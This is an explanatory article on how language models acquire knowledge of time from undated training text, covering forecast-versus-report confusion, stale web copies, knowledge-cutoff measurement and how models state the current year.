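# How language models reason about time when their training text mixes forecasts with reported fact

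## How a model learns about time from undated text

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time, each based on the text before it. It learns to do this from a corpus of web pages, books, code and other writing that can run to trillions of words. People wrote this material over decades, some of it about what had already happened and some about what they expected to happen, and most of it reaches the model without a reliable date. The developer stops collecting text at some point, trains the model and releases it months later, and the public may use it for years. The model's answers about what has happened, what year it is and where its own knowledge ends must therefore come from this mostly undated text or from what the developer adds afterwards.

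### What training rewards

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, consists of next-token prediction. A token is a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text from the corpus, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then looks up the token that did come next and nudges the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that this token becomes slightly more probable. The quantity that training tries to make small, averaged over the corpus, is

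loss = −log P(next token | preceding tokens)

After this stage, the model is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it receives. Post-training then turns it into an assistant in stages, beginning with supervised finetuning on example conversations.

The pretraining loss is computed only from tokens and has no term for whether a sentence is true, or whether the event it describes has happened, is due next month or belongs to a novel. OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) explains that pretraining supplies only examples of fluent language, with no "true/false" labels attached to statements. The accompanying technical paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), describes the task as density estimation, which means matching the distribution of the text. A model that matched this distribution perfectly would reproduce a mistaken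 prediction as often as people had published it in that context.

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, observed this using invented claims. They resumed pretraining partly trained versions of OLMo, a model with public training data. Every hundred steps, they inserted a short passage about invented entities, such as the fortieth government of Mars. After each exposure, the probability the model assigned to the passage's claims jumped, then fell as training continued on other text. Ten exposures produced a lasting gain that extended to rewordings of the same claim.

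This evidence comes from pretraining itself, and it supports the view that repeating a claim makes it more probable to a model, whether or not it is true. The invented passages read like encyclopaedia entries, so the experiment doesn't show how a model treats text that is recognisably fiction. The tests also measured the probability of a sentence's ending, not what an assistant would assert when a user asks.

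### The kinds of text and the clues that separate them

A report, written after an event, states that the event happened. Forecast text, which includes predictions, plans, schedules and speculation, describes an event before it happens. Fiction and satire describe events that never take place, often in the same grammar as a report. Stale and misdated copies include reposts under a new date and old pages that a crawler fetches again years later. These copies are hard to handle because the original may have been accurate when it appeared.

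The mix of forecasts and reports depends on the event. Gossen, Demidova and Risse (2017), in *Extracting Event-Centric Document Collections from Large-Scale Web Archives*, distinguish an event's lead time, when pages about it appear in advance, from its cool-down time, when pages continue to appear afterwards. Elections and Olympic Games have both, but the Fukushima accident had no lead time. Forecast text about specific events therefore mostly covers events that were scheduled in advance.

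Language models can blend old and new versions of official statistics. Agencies publish a first estimate of economic growth for a quarter and revise it later, and both numbers stay on the web. In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet for past US growth figures and found that its answers mixed the first estimate with the revised one, whichever of the two they requested. They suggest that text without clear date stamps is the likely reason, but they tested a finished model, so this explanation is an inference.

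A careful human reader would sort such pages by a handful of clues, and every one of them can fail.

Tense is the most pervasive cue to time in undated text. Past tense suggests a report and future tense a forecast, reliably enough that researchers use a model's choice of verb tense to estimate which year it treats as the present. But novels set in 2050 use the past tense, and newspaper headlines report yesterday's result in the present tense. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar et al., 2026) describes two other ways tense can mislead. A sentence that starts "In 2025 there is" may go on to mention an election that is only scheduled. And a sentence that begins in 2030 and recounts what people said about 2027 will refer to 2027 in the past tense, regardless of when it is read.

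Modal verbs such as "will" and "may" mark a forecast at the time of writing, but they remain in the text after the event has passed. They are also common in reports of election results, since the winner "will" take office in January.

Bylines and datelines would help more if they survived data preparation. C4, a widely used corpus, was built from a single April 2019 snapshot of the web archive Common Crawl. A filter deleted every line without closing punctuation, which usually removed a publication date on its own line. The crawl date gives only the latest date a page could have been written, and Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, call the true date of writing "often impossible to obtain" for web pages. As a substitute, they looked up when the Internet Archive had first recorded each address in a large sample. By that estimate, 92% of the pages came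 from 2011 to 2019, and some were ten to twenty years older than the snapshot.

Text often contains many dates, but they may not be the date it was written. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) points out that a news article may discuss historical events or scheduled future ones, so even a correct publication date does not establish when the events in the article happen.

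### Date and type as hidden variables

Statisticians call a quantity hidden when it shapes the data without appearing in them. A document's date of writing and its type are both of this sort. Write *d* for the date and *k* for the type. The best possible predictor of the next token would then behave as if it computed

P(next token | text) = Σ P(*d*, *k* | text) × P(next token | text, *d*, *k*)

with the sum running over all dates and types. In words, it works out from the text so far what sort of page this probably is and when somebody wrote it, then predicts accordingly. Nobody needs to program this in. A page that opens with the opening hours of polling stations will probably continue with "will", and a model that picks up on such things earns a lower loss.

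However, training rewards a model for recognising a preview only when this helps it predict the rest of that preview. It does not directly require the model to discount previews when a user later asks who won. Experiments are needed to determine whether the model does this, because it cannot be inferred from the loss function alone.

Guessing the date from context can also go wrong in a conversation. The LessWrong forum post *Was Barack Obama still serving as president in December?* gives answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, to questions that name a month but no year. The model answered yes to the question in the title, and also answered that mammoths were still alive in December. A person would take "December" to mean the most recent one. The model seems to infer the year from when such a sentence would normally be written, and a sentence about Obama still serving as president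 would normally date from his presidency. This is a guess about the mechanism, but it fits the answers.

### An election with invented numbers

Suppose that Adams, the favourite, runs against Baker in an election, and Baker wins. The numbers in this example are made up. When the developer stops collecting text, shortly after the vote, the corpus holds 600 pages of forecasts that Adams will win, 300 pages of forecasts that Baker will win, and 100 reports that Baker won. Two years later, a new corpus contains the same 900 pages of forecasts and 5,000 reports.

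| | Data end just after the vote | Data end two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast text / reports | 900 / 100 | 900 / 5,000 |
| Share of pages that treat the vote as still to come | 90% | 15% |
| Winner by frequency alone | Adams 60%, Baker 40% | Adams 10%, Baker 90% |
| Winner with document type inferred | Baker | Baker |
| Same, but 5% of forecasts pass for reports | Adams 21%, Baker 79% | Adams under 1%, Baker over 99% |

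A model that follows frequency alone would describe the election as upcoming if trained on the first corpus, and would name Adams if asked for a winner. Trained on the second, it would get both the timing and the winner right without having learned to tell a forecast from a report, because reports outnumber forecasts in that corpus.

A model that infers document type treats the 600 pages on Adams as good evidence of what people expected, but not as evidence against a reported result. A hundred reports are enough to settle its answer, and the other 4,900 don't change it. If the data had ended a week before the vote, with no reports of the result, the frequency model would still have named Adams. The model that infers document type would have answered that an election was due and that its data did not include the result. If it also allowed for the time between the end of its data and the user's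 question, it could add that the vote had probably taken place by now.

It is too generous to assume that a model sorts forecasts from reports perfectly, so the last row of the table assumes that one forecast in twenty passes for a report. The model then treats 30 pages as reports that Adams won, which is wrong, and 15 as reports that Baker won, which happens to be right. These errors matter when there are only 100 genuine reports, but have little effect when there are 5,000. The same skill at telling documents apart therefore gives worse answers about recent events, which have fewer reports, than about older ones.

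### Thin final months

A model therefore knows scheduled events near the end of its training data mainly through forecasts. It knows unscheduled ones through a few early reports, or not at all. Having few reports is a problem even when they are all correct. For arbitrary facts, which a model can't guess from any pattern, Kalai and colleagues derive a lower limit on a base model's error rate, which is roughly the share of such facts that appear exactly once in training. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, a base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Details of events near the end of the data, such as the vote count in a small district, are more likely to appear only once than details of events from five years earlier.

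People keep writing about a given month for years, in court reports, anniversary pieces, encyclopaedia articles and passing mentions. This later writing about the last months of a corpus does not exist yet when the corpus ends, so those months look sparse beside the ones before them. A model that located the end of its knowledge by where the text thins out would place it too early.

The best evidence for such late accumulation comes from controlled pretraining. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models of up to three billion parameters on 114 monthly releases of Common Crawl, in order from May 2013 to July 2024. At each stage they tested how well the model predicted proper nouns in Wikipedia text from every month. Performance on a given month often peaked years after the model had trained on that month's crawl, even in runs that never went back to older data. They tentatively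 attribute this to a delay in Common Crawl's collection of Wikipedia pages. That would be a delay in crawling more than in writing, but either kind would leave a corpus with little text about its final months.

Other findings are less direct, and they do not all agree. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) asked Meta's Llama 2 questions whose answers change over the years. Its answers fitted 2019 best, although its pretraining data ran to September 2022. They speculate that this is because recent years appear less often in the data, but they did not check. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted which year most often follows the word "In" in the pretraining data of OLMo 2, which run to 2023. It was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second.

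In *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), researchers had GPT-4o-mini list the facts it knew. The number of facts with a given year rose steadily towards the present, reached 549 for 2023 and dropped to 75 for 2024. The model's data end in October 2023, so the count stayed high even for a year they covered only in part. The paper attributes the rise to the growth of the web. That growth raises the counts for recent years, but text about those years is still accumulating when the data end, which lowers them. This shortage probably appears only just before the cutoff for some kinds of fact and much earlier for others.

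### Four meanings of "cutoff"

If knowledge thins out before it stops, a single "knowledge cutoff" cannot describe where it ends. At least four dates go by that name.

The stated cutoff is the date that the developer publishes as the end of either the model's training data or its reliable knowledge. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that this date may refer only to the pretraining data, while user feedback collected later adds a little newer information, and that the model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date.

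*Dated Data* (Cheng et al., 2024) introduced the idea of an effective cutoff, which is defined separately for each source in the training data. For Wikipedia, for example, it is the date of the version that best matches the model's knowledge. The effective cutoff can be well before the stated cutoff because web crawls contain many old copies of pages.

A model's measured cutoff is the last date up to which it answers dated factual questions clearly better than chance. To find it, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) built *LLMLagBench*. They had a DeepSeek model write about 8,400 questions from news articles published from 2021 to 2025, then checked the questions by hand and kept 1,713. The same DeepSeek model graded each tested model's answers from 0 to 2, and a statistical procedure identified the dates at which the average grade dropped.

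The self-reported cutoff is the date that the model gives when a user asks where its knowledge ends. Pęzik and colleagues collected these too:

| Model | Stated | Self-reported | Measured (each drop in accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | December 2023 | February 2023, September 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
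| Grok-4 | November 2024 | Late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |

Even the stated cutoff dates are not quite firm. *Re-Search* (2026) lists June 2024 for GPT-OSS-120B. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it gives a stated cutoff of May 2025 and an estimate of July 2025 based on the model's behaviour. It calls that estimate an effective cutoff, although it is a measured cutoff by the definitions above.

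Measured cutoff dates also depend on the questions used. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on monthly economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. Its accuracy fell to chance after mid-2021, about two years before the last drop in the results from the news questions. Refusals can also be mistaken for ignorance. In *TiEBe* (2025), a test of recall of notable events, the Brazilian model Sabiá-3 often declined to answer even about events from before its stated cutoff.

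Pęzik and colleagues suggest that the early drops in the table may reflect separate phases of training. But at least seven models from six developers share a drop on the same day, 26 February 2023, which points to a common cause, perhaps in the questions.

Of the 23 models for which Pęzik and colleagues list a stated date, 17 gave an earlier date when asked and the other six gave the same date. Late accumulation predicts earlier dates, but it does not easily explain why GPT-OSS-120B's answer, September 2021, was nearly three years early. That is also the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, so the date may have come from text by or about earlier chatbots. Pęzik and colleagues raise cautious post-training as a possible cause. Four of the six exact matches are Meta's Llama models, which looks more like a date the developer supplied than one the models worked out from their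 data.

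## Old pages in new web crawls

A user cannot tell from a model's stated cutoff how old most of its training data are. A developer may include the 2023 version of an encyclopaedia article once and the 2019 version ten times without noticing. Models assign higher probability to repeated claims, so the model's answers could then follow the older version. In *Dated Data*, Cheng and colleagues used the effective cutoff to look for this mismatch between the stated cutoff and the age of the data.

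### Dating a model by its Wikipedia

Wikipedia suits this test because its articles change constantly and every past version remains available with its date. Cheng and colleagues took about 5,000 of the most edited articles and collected each one as it stood every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They ran the opening 512 tokens of every version through a model and computed its perplexity, which comes from the same probabilities as the training loss:

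perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log P(token | preceding tokens))

Here N is the number of tokens, and the sum runs over all of them. A perplexity of 10 means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

For each month, Cheng and colleagues averaged the perplexities after discarding the highest and lowest 2.5%, because an article occasionally turns into a redirect for a month. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. Every month contains the same articles, so differences in subject matter cannot explain the low point. The curves are often shallow, though, and the researchers advise reading the result as a spread of dates.

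The method works well where one version dominates the training data. The Pile, an open collection of text, includes the March 2020 version of Wikipedia three times. Three model families trained only on the Pile (Pythia, GPT-J and GPT-Neo) had their lowest perplexity on that version. The result was similar for news articles, which seldom exist in several versions. When New York Times articles were sorted by month of publication, these models' perplexity rose in early 2020, when the Pile's web data end.

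RedPajama's training data include the March 2023 Wikipedia, but its perplexity was lowest on article versions from around mid-2019. To find out why, Cheng and colleagues searched the training data for texts resembling each article. They kept texts within 20% edit distance of a dated version and assigned each to the month of the closest version. Over 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data matched versions from before 2023. Most of these came from web crawls, and their dates clustered around the perplexity minimum.

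That is a correlation in a finished model, but Pythia comes closer to a controlled pretraining experiment. Its developers trained one version on the Pile and another on a deduplicated Pile. Deduplication removed the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia. The sharp minimum disappeared, and the effective cutoff moved earlier, towards the older copies in the web data. Both models' training data included the newest version, so the number of copies seems to matter as well as the date of the latest one.

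The gap is larger in some newer models. Van Adrichem and colleagues reran the method and got May 2019 for Llama 3.1 8B and October 2018 for the smallest OLMo 2, although both models' data run to December 2023. The estimates for two sizes of Llama 3.2 were eighteen months apart, which suggests that the low points in perplexity are not sharp. In their tests, verb tense gave a better estimate of where pretraining data end overall, but perplexity on Wikipedia was meant to date only the Wikipedia text.

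### How old pages get into a new snapshot

Common Crawl has scanned the web regularly since 2008. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that it has captured pages 194.9 billion times and that a typical crawl lasts about two weeks. The label on each snapshot gives the dates of its crawl. *Krutrim LLM* (2024), which describes a language model for Indian languages, cites Common Crawl's estimate that a typical snapshot has about 3 billion pages, of which 2 billion also appeared in earlier snapshots.

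*The Dawn of Today's Popular Domains* (2017) examined 18 years of archived German pages and found that the mix of page ages stayed stable even as the web grew. About 55% of a site's addresses disappeared within a year, but enough survived for any crawl to pick up many old pages.

In 2021, Dodge and colleagues found old pages in C4. They dated pages by the Internet Archive's first record of each address, which can be earlier or later than the date the text was written. The Archive sometimes finds a page many months after its publication, which makes the page look too new. An address can also be much older than its text. For example, a newspaper's front page first archived in 2005 may hold stories from this morning. The Archive had records for only about 65% of the addresses, so the ages of the rest are unknown.

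*Who's in and who's out?* (2024), an audit of a dataset of images and captions, found much worse coverage, with Archive records for only 22.7% of a million image addresses. *Carbon Dating The Web* (2013) defends using crawl dates to estimate a page's age by arguing that search engines usually find new pages soon after publication. That assumption is reasonable for news articles and blog posts, which seldom change afterwards, but it fails for Wikipedia, where an article can keep its address for twenty years while editors rewrite all of it. Matching the wording to dated versions, as Cheng and colleagues did, dates the text itself, but only works for sources that keep their old versions.

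A crawler that visits Wikipedia in 2023 receives the 2023 text, so the older versions in a 2023 snapshot probably come from other sites that copied an article once and never updated it. The Falcon RefinedWeb corpus supports this explanation. It excludes wikipedia.org, but Cheng and colleagues found Wikipedia text from other sites in the data, and a model trained only on this corpus had an effective cutoff for Wikipedia of around January 2020.

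### Why duplicates survive

Developers try to remove repeated pages, but they can miss copies that differ slightly. In the Falcon data, Cheng and colleagues found two copies of the article on the Qing dynasty with passages that differed only in their footnote numbers. Two copies of the article on Natalie Portman in C4 differed only in spaces and line breaks. RedPajama's web data even contained ten identical copies of the article on Adam Sandler.

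Renumbered footnotes can stop a filter from recognizing two versions of a page as near-duplicates. Filters commonly break each page into short overlapping runs of words and check how many of them the two pages share. Suppose a 1,000-word article has 40 footnote marks, each attached to a word, and an editor adds a new footnote at the top, which raises all 40 numbers by one. The article has 996 five-word runs, and each changed mark alters five of them, so the two versions share 796 of 1,196 distinct runs, or 67%. A filter that requires 80% similarity to remove a page would keep both. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023) uses that threshold, though with runs of a different length. It also points out that developers usually remove duplicates within each source separately, so a Wikipedia article can remain in both the official Wikipedia copy and the web data.

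Other repeats remain on purpose. FineWeb, a large corpus drawn from Common Crawl, is deduplicated within each snapshot but not between snapshots. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) reports that every additional method tried for removing repeats across snapshots made the resulting models worse. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a collection of state-media articles that inherits this choice, has 79 million English articles, but only 21 million after keeping one copy per web address.

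Repeated crawling probably makes text from the final months an even smaller share of a corpus. An article that has been online since 2015 can enter the corpus once with every snapshot, while an article from the last month can enter only once. If nobody takes down a preview of the 2016 Olympics, crawlers keep collecting its forecasts years after the Games ended. Reports of the Games accumulate in the same way, so repetition favours old events over recent ones but does not necessarily favour forecasts over reports of the same event.

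When developers remove repeats across snapshots, they must choose which copy to keep. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) keeps the most recently crawled copy, and under 20% of the pages collected around 2020 remained. *CCAligned* (2019), a collection of translated web pages, keeps the longest text found at each address, which cut 169.4 billion documents to 29.6 billion. If a page has become shorter since an earlier crawl, this rule keeps the outdated version.

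### Asking about dated events

Calculating perplexity requires the probabilities a model assigns to tokens, which are often unavailable for commercial models. *LLMLagBench*, published in November 2025, needs only the model's answers. Pęzik and colleagues started with about 80,000 news items and grouped each day's stories by topic. The stories they selected had appeared in ten outlets on average, so the test covers well-reported events.

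As part of their manual check, they rejected questions about scheduled events, such as the date of a film premiere, because a model could answer them from an earlier announcement. They kept questions that nobody could have answered beforehand, such as who was shot outside a New York hotel on 4 December 2024. They prompted each model not to speculate and to write "I don't know" if it did not know the answer. On a sample of 500 questions, the automatic grades agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

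To find where knowledge drops, they put the grades in order of event date and ran a changepoint algorithm called PELT. It divides the series into stretches, each with its own average. In its usual form for detecting shifts in an average, it minimises

Σ (grade − average of its stretch)² + penalty × number of divisions

Suppose that six grades are 2, 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0, and the penalty for each division is 3. Without a division, the average is 1 and the squared differences from it total 6. A division in the middle reduces the squared differences to zero but adds the penalty, so the total falls to 3. Another division would add 3 and gain nothing, so the algorithm stops at one, and the number of drops doesn't have to be specified in advance.

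The dates for Claude Sonnet 4 appear below beside those of three Google models, with the share of questions each model refused after its last drop:

| Model | Stated | Self-reported | Measured | Refusals after last drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 | 99% |
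| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 | 46% |
| Gemma 3 4B | August 2024 | November 2023 | January 2024 | 13% |

For Claude Sonnet 4, the last measured date is close to the stated one, and the model's own answer is eight months too early. The result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is harder to interpret. On the live leaderboard of Pęzik and colleagues, its average grade falls to exactly zero in July 2024, the month it gives as its own cutoff, and it refuses almost everything after that. A model that has learned to decline questions about events after a certain date would produce this pattern even if its training data continued for another six months.

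Models that keep answering questions about events after their cutoff add a different kind of error, because some of their guesses are right. Pęzik and colleagues mention a tennis semi-final with two possible winners, and a question about the date of George Foreman's death where the grader might give credit for replying that he is still alive. One Polish model earned full marks on 7.9% of 252 questions about events after its cutoff. That rate is too low to hide a large drop in accuracy, but a few correct answers about late events do not prove that a model has data on them.

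### Why some models show two drops

Pęzik and colleagues suggest separate training phases, which for Claude Sonnet 4 would mean a first round on data up to early 2023 and a second on a smaller amount of later text. This is possible, but their own figures can also be explained without a second round.

There are only about seven questions per week, so a few hard ones can lower a month's average. On the leaderboard, GPT-3.5 Turbo's average fell from 1.43 in July 2021 to 0.86 in August, then rose to 1.29 in September. Claude Opus 4.5, a much newer model whose training data certainly extends past that date, also dipped in August 2021 and recovered. The same thing happened in March 2023, just after the drop that so many models share. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 1.61 to 1.11 that month and had recovered by May, while Llama 3.3 70B fell from 1.18 to 0.61 and never recovered. A set of hard questions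 probably explains why the drops share a date, although some of the models did have less information about events from then on.

Refusals may also explain a drop. Claude Sonnet 4's average grade fell from 1.25 to 0.93 at its first drop, while its refusals rose from 28.7% to 46.8%. If a refusal scores zero, the questions it answered averaged about 1.75 both before and after the drop. This means it declined more often after February 2023, but its answers did not get worse. It may have declined because it knew less, so thinner data could still explain the drop. By the same calculation, GPT-OSS-120B's answers did get worse, averaging about 0.77 before its only drop and 0.28 after it.

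An algorithm that fits flat stretches will turn a gradual decline into steps. The leaderboard lists two drops for GPT-5, in June and October 2024, around a stated cutoff of 30 September. Its monthly averages were 1.46 in June, 0.91 in July, 0.89 in August, 0.51 in September, 0.36 in October and 0.03 in December. That looks more like one decline over half a year than two separate drops, as one would expect if text about the final months had not yet accumulated. The decline can also be steep. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 1.57 in November 2024, two months before its stated cutoff, to 0.14 in January.

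### When both measurements are right

Llama 3.1 8B has a stated cutoff of December 2023. The assistant version's only drop on the news questions is in March 2023, and the base model's cutoff, estimated from perplexity on Wikipedia, is May 2019. These dates span nearly five years, but all three could be correct.

Stale copies of web pages can lead a model to give outdated answers about the present without changing its measured cutoff. The answer to "Who manages the team?" can change from year to year, so old pages compete with new ones. The winner of a particular match stays the same, and pages from 2019, however many there are, cannot contradict a report of a 2022 match because they do not mention it.

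Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, warns on its *knowledge cutoffs* page that a model with an older effective cutoff may repeat outdated facts as if they were current. *Dated Data* measured perplexity and did not test whether models give outdated answers. The best support for the warning comes from Llama 2. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, its answers to questions about changing facts
best matched 2019. Its effective cutoff for Wikipedia was also much earlier than its stated cutoff. The two findings agree, but nobody has shown that the old copies caused the old answers. Testing this would require training the same model with and without those copies and comparing the answers.

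The page version with the lowest perplexity may also be a poor guide to which facts a model has learned. Perplexity is an average over 512 tokens, and a new manager's name may take up three of them. Most of the rest is wording that editors changed for other reasons or left alone. A model could have its lowest perplexity on the 2019 wording and still have learned the current manager's name from many news articles.

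Question answering has the opposite weakness, since a wrong answer or a refusal does not show that the fact was missing from the training data. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* reports that leading models encode nearly all the facts in its tests but fail to recall many of them. Comparisons across model sizes also suggest that recall affects the results. Cheng and colleagues found the same effective cutoff in Pythia models from under half a billion to 12 billion parameters. The two sizes of Gemma 3 in the table have the same stated cutoff, but the last drop comes four months earlier in the smaller one. A measured cutoff therefore depends partly on how well a model recalls what it learned. Qian and colleagues go further by checking, for each fact, whether a model's stated knowledge matches its answers.

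Llama 3.1 8B's training data do end in December 2023, so that is the right date to give for its cutoff. But a user who wants to know who holds an office today also needs to know that the model may be repeating a page from years before that cutoff.

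## Two answers to what year it is

A model's answer about who holds an office "now" also depends on the year it treats as the present. Van Adrichem and colleagues measured that year in two ways. The associative current year is the one implied by the model's choice of verb tense, and the declarative current year is the one it gives when asked what year it is. In finished assistants, both usually fall within a year of the end of the training data, but the experiments suggest that they are separate pieces of knowledge. Models acquire them at different stages of training, and changing one often leaves the other unchanged.

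### The turn from "was" to "will"

The associative task gives a model the first words of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and reads off the probabilities of the next word. The researchers add up the probabilities of "was" and "were", then those of "is", "are" and "will". They repeat this for every year in a range. The associative current year is the first year *y* for which

P(was, were | "In *y* there") < P(is, are, will | "In *y* there")

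With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Year in the prompt | was, were | is, are, will |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| 2021 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| 2022 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 2023 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| 2024 | 0.16 | 0.78 |

The past tense leads by 0.08 in 2022 and trails by 0.19 in 2023, so this model's associative current year is 2023. The rest of the probability goes to other words, but ignoring those words has little effect because the five verbs accounted for over 90% of the total probability on average in the models that van Adrichem and colleagues tested.

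The switch in tense also appeared with odder prompts, such as "In the magic show in 2015, there magically", for which the researchers sorted a dictionary's worth of verbs by tense. They also put the verb before the year and compared whole sentences, such as "The mood was celebratory in 2015" and "The mood is celebratory in 2015". Both versions became more probable as the year approached the end of the training data, and both dropped sharply there. This result is weaker support for a switch between tenses than it may seem, because it shows only that later years become improbable in either tense.

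The main test covered 13 base models. On average, the associative current year missed the end of the training data by 0.85 years. The perplexity method for Wikipedia text missed by 2.71 years. When the prompt named a month as well, the average error was 0.75 years. Some of the results:

| Model | Data end | Perplexity | Tense, by year | Tense, by month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | September 2020 | March 2020 | 2019 | July 2020 |
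| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | June 2019 | 2021 | January 2023 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | May 2019 | 2022 | April 2023 |
| OLMo2-1B | December 2023 | October 2018 | 2023 | January 2024 |
| OLMo2-7B | December 2023 | September 2018 | 2024 | January 2029 |

OLMo2-7B's year-level estimate is one year late, but its month-level estimate is five years late, which accounts for more than half of the total month-level error. The other twelve models are off by less than five months on average. The study does not explain why OLMo2-7B differs. The prompt's word order, as in "In 2024 January there", is rare in English, so the model may have had few examples to learn from.

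The averages need some care because the 13 models have only two cutoff years between them, so guessing 2023 for every model would be off by just 1.15 years on average. The test also separated the two groups, which is more informative. It placed the five models trained on the Pile, whose data end in 2020, at 2019 or 2020, and the other eight between 2021 and 2024. Eight models turned a year or two early, and only OLMo2-7B turned late.

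### What the training text contributes

Ai2 published OLMo 2's training data, so researchers can compare the result with the text the model was trained on. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025) describes two stages of pretraining. The first uses about 3.9 trillion tokens, over 95% of them from the web. The second takes 5–10% of the computation and uses selected web pages, academic papers, encyclopaedia text and synthetic mathematics problems.

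Van Adrichem and colleagues took a portion of each stage's data and built two models from nothing but counts. The stricter one counts how often each of the five verbs directly follows the exact words "In 2015 there", and does the same for every other year. The looser one counts sentences that contain "in 2015" and any of the five verbs, wherever they stand. Applying the same definition to these counts gives the current year that each body of text implies:

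| | First stage | Second stage |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 2021 | 2023 |
| OLMo2-7B | 2022 | 2024 |
| Exact-phrase counts | 2020 | 2024 |
| Same-sentence counts | 2017 | 2023 |

All four moved forward when the data changed. Within a stage, the smaller model's year barely changed between checkpoints. The counts also predicted the models' tenses better than a baseline that used the same share of past verbs for every year, and the exact-phrase counts came closest. This evidence comes from pretraining itself and makes a good case that the turning year comes from the text. The study did not run a stricter test, which would train the same model twice, once without the future-tense sentences about recent years.

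The study counts verbs and does not sort documents by type, so its results suggest but do not show that the turning year reflects the balance between forecasts, which use "will", and reports, which use "was". Suppose a corpus ends in December 2023 and contains 300 forward-looking sentences about each recent year. It also contains 900 sentences that look back on 2020, 600 on 2021, 350 on 2022 and 150 on 2023. The turning year is then 2023, the first year with more forward-looking sentences than backward-looking ones. If people had been slower to write about 2022, and only 250 sentences looked back on it, the turning year would be 2022, although the corpus covers all of 2023. A delay in reporting on recent years would therefore explain why most of the 13 models turn early. Doubling the whole corpus would not change the turning year, which depends only on the ratio between the two kinds of sentences.

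Newspaper counts loosely fit this account. *Extracting Collective Expectations about the Future from Large Text Collections* (Jatowt and Au Yeung, 2011) used software to find expressions of time in about 3.6 million news articles from 1990 to 2010. About 7 million expressions referred to a time before the article appeared and 2.7 million to a time after it. References in both directions fell sharply about two months from the publication date. If web text behaves similarly, most forecasts about an event appear shortly before it, many of the reports appear shortly after it, and the reports eventually outnumber the forecasts. For a given year, this would happen soon enough for a tense test to give a year near the end of the data. However, the articles came from searches on 61 topics, and the software counted dates, not tenses.

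The inference is weaker because the test groups "is" and "are" with "will". A sentence written in 2023 about conditions in 2023 shifts the turning year, even though it isn't a forecast, in the same direction as a forecast would.

The date the models are supposed to match isn't exact either. Walsh and colleagues list, among the second-stage data, a copy of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange from 30 September 2024, nine months after the cutoff used in the tense study. The copy makes up about 0.15% of that pool, which is too little to explain much, but OLMo2-7B's answer of 2024 may be slightly less wrong than it looks.

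### The year a model states

For the declarative task, van Adrichem and colleagues used ten prompts. A base model continues text such as "Today, the year is", and an assistant answers questions such as "As of today, what is the year?" The researchers take the model's most probable answer to each prompt, average the ten years and round the result. The table shows OLMo2-1B's answers, their standard deviation across prompts and the average probability the model gave them. The last two rows show results from the researchers' own finetuning runs.

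| OLMo2-1B after | Stated year | Spread (years) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage of pretraining | 2015 | 2.3 | 4.3% |
| Second stage of pretraining | 2011 | 15.0 | 6.1% |
| Supervised finetuning, as released | 2023 | 0 | 60.0% |
| Finetuning on unchanged data | 2023 | 0 | 47.5% |
| Finetuning on data without years | 2021 | 0 | 19.0% |

When asked what year it is, the base model gives scattered answers, and their average matches neither the end of its training data nor the most common year in that data. After supervised finetuning on Tülu 3, a public collection of example conversations, the model answers 2023 to all ten prompts, which is also the most common year in those conversations.

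Finetuning could have this effect because it teaches a model to answer questions, or because it shows the model many mentions of 2023. To separate these explanations, the researchers deleted every training example that contained a number of 1000 or more, which left 76% of the data, and finetuned the base model on the rest. Nine of the ten prompts then produced a year, and it was always 2021. Training on question answering was therefore enough to make the answers agree.

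It is unclear where 2021 came from. It must have survived from pretraining or come from undated hints in the conversations. Text by or about older chatbots is a possible source, both for this answer and for GPT-OSS-120B's self-reported cutoff of September 2021, but nobody has checked.

In eight further runs, the researchers kept all the examples but added a constant to every number from 1000 to 9999. The shifts ranged from 35 years back to 200 years forward. Seven of the models gave exactly the shifted year, and the eighth was one year off. The model whose conversations were shifted forward 200 years gave the current year as 2223.

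Ten matching answers are therefore poor evidence that a model knows the date. They mainly reflect the years in the example conversations, which all predate the model's release. OLMo2-7B came out in November 2024 and answered 2023 from the day of its release. These runs used a small open model, so they don't show how much the years in example conversations matter for a commercial assistant with much longer post-training.

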